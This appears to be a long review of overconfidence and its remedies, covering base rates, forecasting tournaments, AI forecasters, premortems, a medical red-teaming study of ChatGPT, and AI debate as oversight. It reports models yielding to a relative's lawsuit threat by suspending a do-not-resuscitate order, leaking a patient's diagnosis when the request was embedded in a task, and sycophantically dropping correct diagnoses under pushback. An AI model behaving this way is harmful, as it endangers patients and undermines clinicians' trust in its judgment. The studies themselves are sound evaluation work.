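The trial can't show how much of the gain came from base rates because the module taught several principles at once. Chang and colleagues say later work should separate them. Their review of earlier research does suggest that teaching people to use a reference class reduces base-rate neglect more than warning them about it. A hospital would therefore do better to give its staff base rates than to warn them about bias.

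The volunteers were also unusual. Two-thirds had some graduate education, and they chose which questions to answer. They learned within months whether they had been right, whereas many clinicians never learn how a case turned out.

Besides training forecasters, the project put them in teams and moved its most accurate 2% into elite groups of "superforecasters". Mellers et al. (2014) found that training, teams and elite groups each improved calibration and resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). Using algorithms to combine forecasts helped further. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that all four methods together beat the simple average of the crowd.

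### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament data to study how training, teams and tracking affect forecasts. Their model divides forecasting skill into three parts. Bias is error in a predictable direction, information is how much the forecaster knows that is relevant to the outcome, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

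They illustrate the parts with an example in which someone tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The base rate is 25%. The Brier scores below follow from the rules of the game, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
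| Has a bias: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Has information and noise: sees the first toss, but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The noisy forecaster does worse than someone who only quotes the base rate, even though she has seen a real toss. Clinicians can also do worse than the base rate if they react to details unrelated to the disease.

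Satopää and colleagues found that reducing noise played the largest role in all three methods, even training, which was designed to reduce bias. According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, training had a small effect on noise and teamwork a large one. Teams also gained information on short-range questions and reduced bias on long-range ones.

A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. Simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex algorithms also reduce bias and extract more information.

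The coin game shows why. Suppose many forecasters see the first toss, and each mistakes a different unrelated toss for the second. When the first toss is heads, about half of them say 100% and half say 0%, so their average is the correct 50%. If they all mistake the same unrelated toss for the second, they all give the same wrong forecast, and averaging doesn't correct it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises this concern about forecasters who privately consult the same AI.

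Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. If everyone thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, their average forecast for two heads in a row is 36%, however many people take part, when the true chance is 25%. Base-rate neglect is a shared bias because it makes nearly everyone too confident in a positive test for a rare disease. A second opinion can therefore reduce random error without correcting overconfidence that both people share.

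### Pushing an average away from 50%

Forecasting teams often move an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and each of three doctors has a different test result that would by itself raise the probability to 70%. The average of their estimates is 70%, but someone who saw all three results would estimate 93%, because each result multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings them to 12.7 to 1.

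A second reason is that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone who should say 97% can easily say 80% by mistake but can't say 114%, so averages drift toward the middle.

The usual adjustment to an average forecast converts it to odds and raises them to a power greater than one. A power of three turns 70% into 93%, which is right if three doctors each say 70% based on separate test results. If they have all read the same test result, the right answer is still 70%, and the adjustment makes the forecast overconfident. Its average Brier score would then be 0.26, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

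For rare events, the adjustment can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Go back to the disease that 1% of patients have, and suppose that two doctors have each seen a different alarm. Each correctly puts the chance of illness at 15%. Their average is also 15%, and pushing it away from 50% by squaring the odds gives 3%. If the alarms are independent, the right answer is 77%. Both estimates are far above the 1% base rate, so the evidence points toward illness, and the average needs to move away from the base rate and not from 50%. The exact calculation multiplies the two doctors' odds and divides by the odds before either alarm:

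(18/99 × 18/99) ÷ (1/99) = 3.27, or 77%

This calculation requires the base rate and assumes that the alarms are independent. If the second alarm repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the answer falls to 25%.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Language models now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters on some kinds of question. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters'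 median on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It has a commercial interest, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, mostly working alone. The institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from those answers and that this becomes less reliable over time. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions, which together count for as much as their 521 dataset questions.

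Another objection is that a system can score well by copying the market without making a forecast of its own. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that when the researchers showed GPT-4.5 the current market forecast, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that forecast and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same months, with the people's forecasts hidden from the bots. It compares the median forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots, and a score below zero means that the professionals did better. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*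 (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time.

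These results support near parity on questions that resolve within months and that anyone can research online. They provide less evidence about problems with little data, which Good Judgment considers its main business and which are common in medicine.

The bots' results also show that adding more forecasts can make the median less accurate. In summer 2026, the median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the median of the best ten. More bots would not have hurt if averaging only cancelled noise, so the weaker ones probably shared errors that biased the median.

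### Base-rate neglect in language models

Forecasting bots often get help with base rates. Metaculus prompts its own bots with a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. A clinician who pastes a case into a chatbot will probably not add one, so a bot's tournament record is a poor guide to how the chatbot will handle her question.

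Direct tests have given mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports more than 5,000 trials in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged probabilities from base rates. The models performed about as well as people, though they followed rules more rigidly. They also condemned a hypothetical person who gave the same judgment they did, so a model may use a base rate and still criticize a clinician for using one. Both models are older than the systems that reached parity in 2026, and newer ones may do better.

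Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of biased coin flips to find the source of the errors. The models updated their estimates roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and their mistakes came mainly from the probabilities they started with. If the same holds in medicine, a model could interpret a test result correctly and still give the wrong probability of disease because it started from the wrong base rate. The obvious fix is to give it the hospital's own figure, but an experiment with coins can't show that this works.

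*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when it was prompted to be overconfident. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Some used an assistant told to forecast like a superforecaster, and others used one told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, which used a weaker model that gave no probabilities.

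With one unusual question removed, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People with the bad assistant may have benefited from its facts and arguments while discounting its probabilities, but the study was not designed to test this. It also measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's overconfidence made its users more overconfident.

### Finding the right base rate

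Asking more people or more models does not supply a missing base rate. Suppose three colleagues all believe that an alarm that catches 90% of cases is right 90% of the time, when it is actually right 15% of the time. Their average is 90%, and extremizing it (moving it further from 50%) gives more than 99%. The hospital can find the true figure only by counting how many past alarms were right.

An AI's stated probability may already include a base rate, possibly the wrong one. Developers often train diagnostic models on collections in which half of the cases are positive. A model that learned from such a collection could display 95% for a patient whose real chance of illness is 15%, as the table of base rates implies. The correction is to multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the real odds of disease to the odds in the training collection:

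19 to 1 is roughly 18 to 1; 18 × (1/99 ÷ 1) = 0.18, or 15%

If the model's estimate already accounts for the hospital's 1% base rate, a clinician who applies that rate again will turn a correct 15% into 0.2%. She needs to know which patients the model's percentage refers to, and she can't learn that from a second reading of the scan.

Even a carefully counted base rate depends on the choice of reference class. Chang and colleagues give the example of the American intelligence assessment, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. They found no record that the analysts had considered a base rate, and they offer three. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, 13% had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and 17% of countries in the Middle East had weapons of at least one of those three kinds. Considering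 any of these base rates might have made the analysts less certain.

But the three figures differ by a factor of four, and they look good partly because Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so an analyst could reasonably have chosen countries with that history as the reference class and started from a much higher figure. One of the replies to Koehler, *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), makes the related point that someone may be permitted, but not required, to adopt a base rate as her probability, depending on how precise it is and how much she knows about the reference class.

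Hospitals face the same choice with every patient. The 1% base rate in the alarm example might be for everyone admitted, while the patient is 82 and has kidney failure. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer people. If the hospital has treated 20 patients like her and two had the disease, the base rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. After one alarm, her chance of illness would be 67% using the 10% base rate, and from 18% to 89% across the interval.

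She may not need a more precise answer. If a cheap, safe blood test is worthwhile whenever the chance of illness is above 5%, her doctor should order it whichever figure is right. If the next step is an operation that makes sense only above 90%, none of the figures justifies it.

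## Devil's advocates, premortems and red teams

A base rate gives a starting probability, but someone still has to weigh the evidence about the case at hand. Adversarial review aims to expose mistakes in that step, and the term covers two activities. In a decision review, people look for flaws in one answer or plan, such as an AI's diagnosis for one patient, before anyone acts on it. In a red-team exercise, people try to make a whole system fail, usually before it goes into use, so that its developers can fix faults that might affect thousands of patients.

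Supporters of devil's advocates or red teams often cite evidence for one to support the other. Experiments in which a critic improved a committee's choice don't show that a red team will find most of a chatbot's faults. Even if a red team finds many faults, that doesn't show that a doctor will notice when the chatbot is wrong about a patient.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the option a group favors. The group writes down its recommendation and the assumptions behind it, the advocate criticizes both, and the group revises or defends its recommendation. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions, and everyone debates both plans.

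Researchers have often compared these methods with an "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommendation that nobody has criticized, much as a clinician does when reading an AI's answer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy produced better results than the expert approach. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods improved group performance.

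Experiments on these methods have mostly used students. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since 1969 and found that the experiments favored devil's advocacy, while case and field studies, which mostly involved working managers, supported dialectical inquiry. A case study can't show what the managers would have decided without the method, so the experiments are better evidence of an effect, though on less realistic decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested middle managers in a laboratory. Groups using either method made better strategic decisions than groups seeking consensus, but accepted those decisions less readily.

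An assigned advocate is still a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two. Each participant considered a case about compensation and learned that two other people also preferred a low amount. In some conditions another person argued for a high amount, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

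*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed up the researchers' earlier study, which found that an assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The follow-up measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Real dissent did better than three versions of the assigned role, in which the others knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought.

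In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published by Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that people can't truly argue with someone who is pretending. Real dissenters also deserve to be taken more seriously because they object only when they disagree. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and a colleague sincerely objects to 12 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. When she objects, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 20% to 50%. An advocate who has to object every time leaves that chance at 20%, unless her arguments contain something new. The same is true of a second AI instructed to object to everything.

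A hospital could have clinicians record their own answers before a case meeting, then ask someone who reached a different answer to present the objections. If nobody disagreed, an assigned devil's advocate might still be better than none.

### When disagreement leads to the right answer

More ideas and livelier discussion don't guarantee a correct decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose among four job candidates, a task with a known right answer. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, which made a weaker candidate look best. These groups could identify the best candidate only by combining what their members knew.

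| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong at the start. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, members stated their preferences and picked the candidate they all liked without exchanging any information.

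Disagreement among people who were all wrong raised groups' success rate from 7% to only 26%, about the 25% expected from picking one of four candidates at random. Having a member who was already right made a larger difference, which is a reason to choose reviewers for their accuracy as well as their willingness to object.

The discussion could also help only because the members knew different things. Three doctors who have read the same AI summary may begin with the same information and preference, like the groups in the first row. A doctor who has examined the patient or read the original notes can add facts that the summary left out.

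Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups whose members either agreed or disagreed beforehand, with and without a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced groups' tendency to look mainly for information that supported their preferred option more than a devil's advocate did. The effect depended partly on confidence, which suggests that people search more evenly when a colleague's disagreement makes them less sure.

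An assigned devil's advocate may still add something to real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, gave groups a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members disagreed beforehand and one of them took that role.

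### Premortems

In a premortem, a team about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has already failed. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, the team collects them, and the planners try to prevent the most likely ones. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the method, intended it to make criticism easier, since nobody has to volunteer as the critic when everyone is asked to find fault. A medical team could do the same with an AI's recommendation. They could imagine that the patient came back a week later much sicker, and then ask what everyone had missed.

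A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington examined what happens when people imagine that an outcome has already occurred. It measured the reasons people produced for the outcome, but did not test whether those reasons later proved correct or led to better decisions. Supporters often claim, in words Collins quotes in *The premortem*, that the technique makes people 30% better at "correctly" identifying reasons, which is too strong.

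In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how the premortem affects confidence. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

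This experiment didn't measure whether decisions were right either, because nobody carried out the plan and the students' confidence couldn't be compared with a result. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. If nine out of ten such plans succeed, a team that drops from 90% confidence to 70% worsens its average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

Reports from practice have the same gap. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the method as a good way to identify risks. A list of risks is useful to a project team, but it doesn't tell us how many failures the team avoided.

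### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. She is supposed to favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of collecting support for her first guess.

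*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a test of the method on 50 working analysts. Half had just been trained in it and used it, and the other half worked as they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given how common the tribes were and which characteristics the person had. The researchers could calculate the right answers from this information. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the others'.

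Adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards worked much better. When exactly one of several explanations is true, their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the analysts' often didn't. If someone gives the four tribes 30%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the total is 150%, and the simplest correction is to divide each figure by 1.5. The researchers used a more refined version of this correction and then averaged different analysts' estimates, which improves accuracy as it does for other forecasts. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

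In 2019 Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written work of 50 analysts on such a task. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced the tendency to favor a first guess was mixed. The two papers probably describe the same people, so they shouldn't count as two tests. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that the method didn't significantly reduce either the bias toward favoring a first guess or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin reported in 2020 that neither the method nor a procedure based on Bayes's rule improved accuracy, but statistical adjustment again produced large gains.

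Part of the trouble is that the table has no natural place for base rates. Suppose 95 of 100 patients with a fever have a common infection and five have a rare one. A rash appears in 20% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones. An analyst would mark the rash as evidence against the common infection and favor the rare one. But 19 patients with a rash have the common infection and four have the rare one, so a patient with a rash has only a 17% chance of having the rare infection. The analyst could enter the base rate as another piece of evidence, but a simple count of marks would still give it too little weight.

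These experiments used well-defined problems with known probabilities. In real intelligence work, the hardest step may be thinking of the right explanation, so a method that makes people list several could still help. But the experiments weaken the claim that the method improves probability judgments, which is the claim that matters most for overconfidence.

### Reflection and debiasing in medicine

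Physicians can act as their own critics through diagnostic reflection. A physician writes down her first diagnosis, then the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it and the findings she would expect but doesn't see. She does the same for other possible diagnoses, then makes a final choice.

Silvia Mamede and colleagues tested this in a 2010 experiment with 36 internal medicine residents. The residents first reviewed some cases, then quickly diagnosed new ones, several of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different cause. Second-year residents did worse on the lookalikes, apparently because the earlier diagnosis came easily to mind. When residents went back over cases with the structured procedure, their accuracy improved. No group reviewed the cases again without the procedure, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

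Telling physicians to be careful does much less. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman and colleagues (2014) gave 204 residents 20 computer-based cases. One year's group was told to work quickly without making mistakes, and the next year's group was told to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case instead of 69, but accuracy was almost the same (45.0% against 44.5%). The residents were not randomly assigned to the groups, though a large benefit would probably still have shown up.

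General training about bias has also had disappointing results. In 2014 Sherbino and colleagues reported a controlled trial with 191 medical students, some of whom attended a 90-minute seminar on strategies for catching their own biases. The seminar did not significantly change how often students were misled by cases designed to exploit those biases.

Structured reflection may do better than a warning because it makes the physician re-examine particular findings. That fits the forecasting research, in which teaching people to use comparable past cases reduced base-rate neglect more than warning them about it did. But reflection can't make up for missing information, such as a blood test that was never ordered.

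### A red team tests ChatGPT

A red team looks for a system's weak points, so it deliberately chooses hard cases. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals in teams that each included at least one physician and one computing specialist. The teams wrote realistic medical requests that they thought would cause the models to make mistakes, and were told to avoid artificial tricks that nobody would use in a clinic.

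The researchers ran 376 requests through three late-2023 versions of ChatGPT, and later through GPT-4o. Two medical students checked every response, and a third broke ties. They counted a response as unsafe if following it could harm a patient, and as inappropriate if it was unsafe, inaccurate, biased or revealed private information.

| Model | Inappropriate responses | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
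| GPT-3.5 | 97 (25.8%) | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 62 (16.5%) | 14 |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 (17.8%) | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20.5%) | 14 |

In all, 303 of 1,504 responses were inappropriate, and 71 of those (4.7% of the total) were unsafe. The teams picked requests they expected to cause trouble, so these figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT endangers patients in ordinary use. All four models are also well behind the current ones.

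The exercise was more useful for the kinds of failure it uncovered. In one request, a relative asked GPT-3.5, which was playing an oncologist, to reverse an 89-year-old patient's decision to refuse resuscitation. The model first suggested a review, but agreed to suspend the patient's decision for the night after the relative threatened to sue the hospital. Models also did worse when the problem was buried in a task. A model would answer no when asked directly whether it is appropriate to leave a patient's medical information in a public place, but when asked to draft a letter containing a patient's diagnosis for the doctor to leave in an office lobby, it wrote the letter.

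Different versions also failed on different requests. At least one of the three newer versions failed on 81 of the 279 requests that GPT-3.5 handled appropriately. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer versions because a failure by any of the three counted, and a model can answer the same request differently on another day. Still, a hospital that tests one version can't assume that the next will pass the same test.

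### From faults found to harm prevented

Chang and colleagues published their requests and responses so that others could test later models with them. They did not fix a model and retest it, and they collected no patient data. They found faults, but their results can't show whether clinicians made fewer errors after deployment. GPT-4o, released after the event, did no better on these requests than GPT-4, though the small gap between them could be due to chance.

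Results from different red-team exercises are also difficult to compare. Yang and colleagues (2026), in a scoping review of how people evaluate the reliability of language models in health care, found that the methods are not standardized enough and called for common definitions, criteria and guidance for evaluators. If a second exercise finds half as many unsafe answers, the model may have improved, or the graders may have been more lenient. To find out, the same graders could score the old and new versions without knowing which was which. The new version should also be tested on new requests, since a developer can fix the specific examples already found without fixing the underlying weakness.

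A red team also doesn't know how many faults it missed. Two teams working separately can estimate this from the number of faults they both found. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all faults, there are about 100 in total, of which the two teams found 58 and missed about 42.

The estimate assumes that a fault on one team's list is no more likely than any other fault to be on the second team's. In practice, some faults are easier to find and both teams tend to list them, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small. If the overlap had been 24, the estimate would be 50 faults with only four missing, even if 100 existed. Teams with different backgrounds should give a better estimate, for the same reason that independent readers make better checks.

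### Why objections may change nothing

A review can reduce harm only if the reviewers find the fault, report it and get someone to fix it:

share of faults fixed = share found × share of those reported × share of those fixed

If a team finds 80% of the serious faults and reports 75% of those, and the developer fixes half of the reported ones, only 30% of the serious faults are fixed. Finding every fault would raise the figure to 37.5%, while fixing every reported fault would raise it to 60%.

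Reviewers may find little if objecting has become a ritual. When the same person has to object at every meeting, colleagues can learn to wait until she has finished, and she may learn to raise points that are easy to answer. Something similar has happened with medication checks in hospitals, where a second nurse usually took part but almost never judged independently.

Reviewers may also keep quiet about what they find. A junior doctor who depends on the head of her department for a reference has reason to soften her criticism of the department's new AI tool. An employee on a developer's red team may feel the same pressure shortly before a product launch. Chang and colleagues argue that people other than a model's creators should evaluate it, partly to limit conflicts of interest, and point out that companies don't have to publish the results of exercises they sponsor.

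Outsiders can have the opposite bias, because people who set out to find faults may be quick to see them. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, the teams that wrote the requests graded the responses first, and the six students who regraded them were among the paper's authors. Publishing the full set of responses lets anyone who doubts a grade check it.

People may report risks frankly and still not act on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, the teams thought of 17.8 reasons why their project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs. They may have had good reasons to keep them, but they may also have been reluctant to give up features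 they liked.

The premortems left that choice to the people who had written the plans. A hospital could instead require the developer to answer every serious finding in writing, and give someone outside the project the power to delay the system's release until a new test shows the fix works.

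## AI critics and AI debate

A hospital could assign an AI system to raise objections, since it can examine every case and has no career to risk by objecting. An AI critic lists the faults in an answer, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether the faults are real. In an AI debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments before the judge chooses between them.

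Suppose an AI has concluded that a patient's chest pain comes from her stomach. An AI critic might point out that nobody repeated her blood test for heart damage. In a debate, one AI would argue that the pain comes from her stomach and another that it comes from her heart, and her doctor would decide after reading both arguments.

### Why a lie may be harder to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, because a debater with a false claim has to keep its story consistent with every fact the opponent can bring up, while the opponent needs only one fact that contradicts it. If that assumption holds, a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognize it after the debate.

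The assumption fails if the judge can't check the facts, because a debater can then invent them. It can also fail if the system defending the truth argues badly. And debate can't help when both answers are wrong. If the right diagnosis is one of the two on offer in 80% of cases, and the doctor picks it in 88% of those, she will be right in about 70% of all cases.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

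*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read the story. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the debaters defended opposing answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotes that matched the text.

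For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers while the judge questioned it. By design, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate also improved the human judges' calibration. They were slightly underconfident. On 65% of questions they were at least 75% sure, and they were right on 94% of those.

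Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges of debates more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. Judges with a single adviser became less accurate, because it helped advisers more when they were defending a wrong answer.

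The result supports the assumption in a setting where a program could confirm every quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right. A clinician can confirm a quote from a guideline, but not a claim about a symptom that nobody asked the patient about. Even with the quotes, judges went wrong most often because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

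### Claims people already have opinions about

People judging an AI debate in a hospital usually start with a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser and answered again.

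Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser, leaving debate ten points ahead. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

Debate also reduced overconfidence, though from a very poor starting point. The average Brier score was 0.335 with the adviser and 0.231 with debate, while always answering 50% would score 0.25.

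Here too the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half of the time, which makes it a weak comparison for debate. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown shows that people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. Under the same assumption, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate.

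These experiments therefore show that debate beats an adviser that is as likely to mislead as to help, but not that it beats ordinary advice from an accurate AI. A debate hides which answer the AI would have given if asked directly, which is useful information when the AI is usually right.

### A persuasive objector that is wrong

The main risk of an AI objector is that it will talk people out of correct answers. In 223 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the single adviser happened to argue against the person's first answer, as a devil's advocate would.

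| First answer | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the adviser argued for the right one | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right, and the adviser argued for the wrong one | 140 | 49.3% |

The objections corrected 62 wrong answers but turned 71 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. People accepted good objections more often than bad ones, but they had started with more right answers than wrong ones. At these rates, an AI that always objects helps only people who are right less than about 60% of the time, and most clinicians should do better than that on routine cases.

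People with mainstream beliefs kept their correct answer in 39.5% of sessions when a wrong adviser opposed it, compared with 60.9% for skeptics.

Debate reduces the risk that someone gives up a right answer, because a second system defends the answer that the first one criticizes. Among people with mainstream beliefs, this happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. A hospital could also tell clinicians that the system objects to everything, but they might then discount its good objections too.

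### Models that give way to wrong objections

A clinician can also lead an AI to abandon a correct answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 versions of eight models, counting each setting for how long a model reasons as a separate version.

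Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. When expert notes included the right diagnosis, models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though they could have achieved this just by copying. When the notes left it out, models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. This drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. It was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, and absent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

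Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue against the model's diagnosis. The table shows how often the model switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

| Model | Clinician right, model wrong | Clinician wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |

GPT-4o adopted almost any position the clinician argued for, so its agreement was worthless as a second opinion. GPT-5 with more reasoning switched to the clinician's position about four times as often when she was right as when she was wrong, so a clinician who persuades it has some reason to feel more confident. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of correct objections, so its refusal to switch is weaker evidence that she is wrong than its agreement is that she is right.

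The effect of the type of objection varied by model. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for hers and 16.5% of the time when she asserted it without giving reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often after a bare assertion (73.9%) than after a reasoned objection (42.9%).

Two inexpensive changes helped. In all three models tested, adding a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced how often the models repeated clinician suggestions that experts thought could lead to a patient's death, from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter kept 73.1% of the helpful suggestions. These results come from simulations with models that have since been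 replaced, so the rates will have changed.

### One objection that the judge can check

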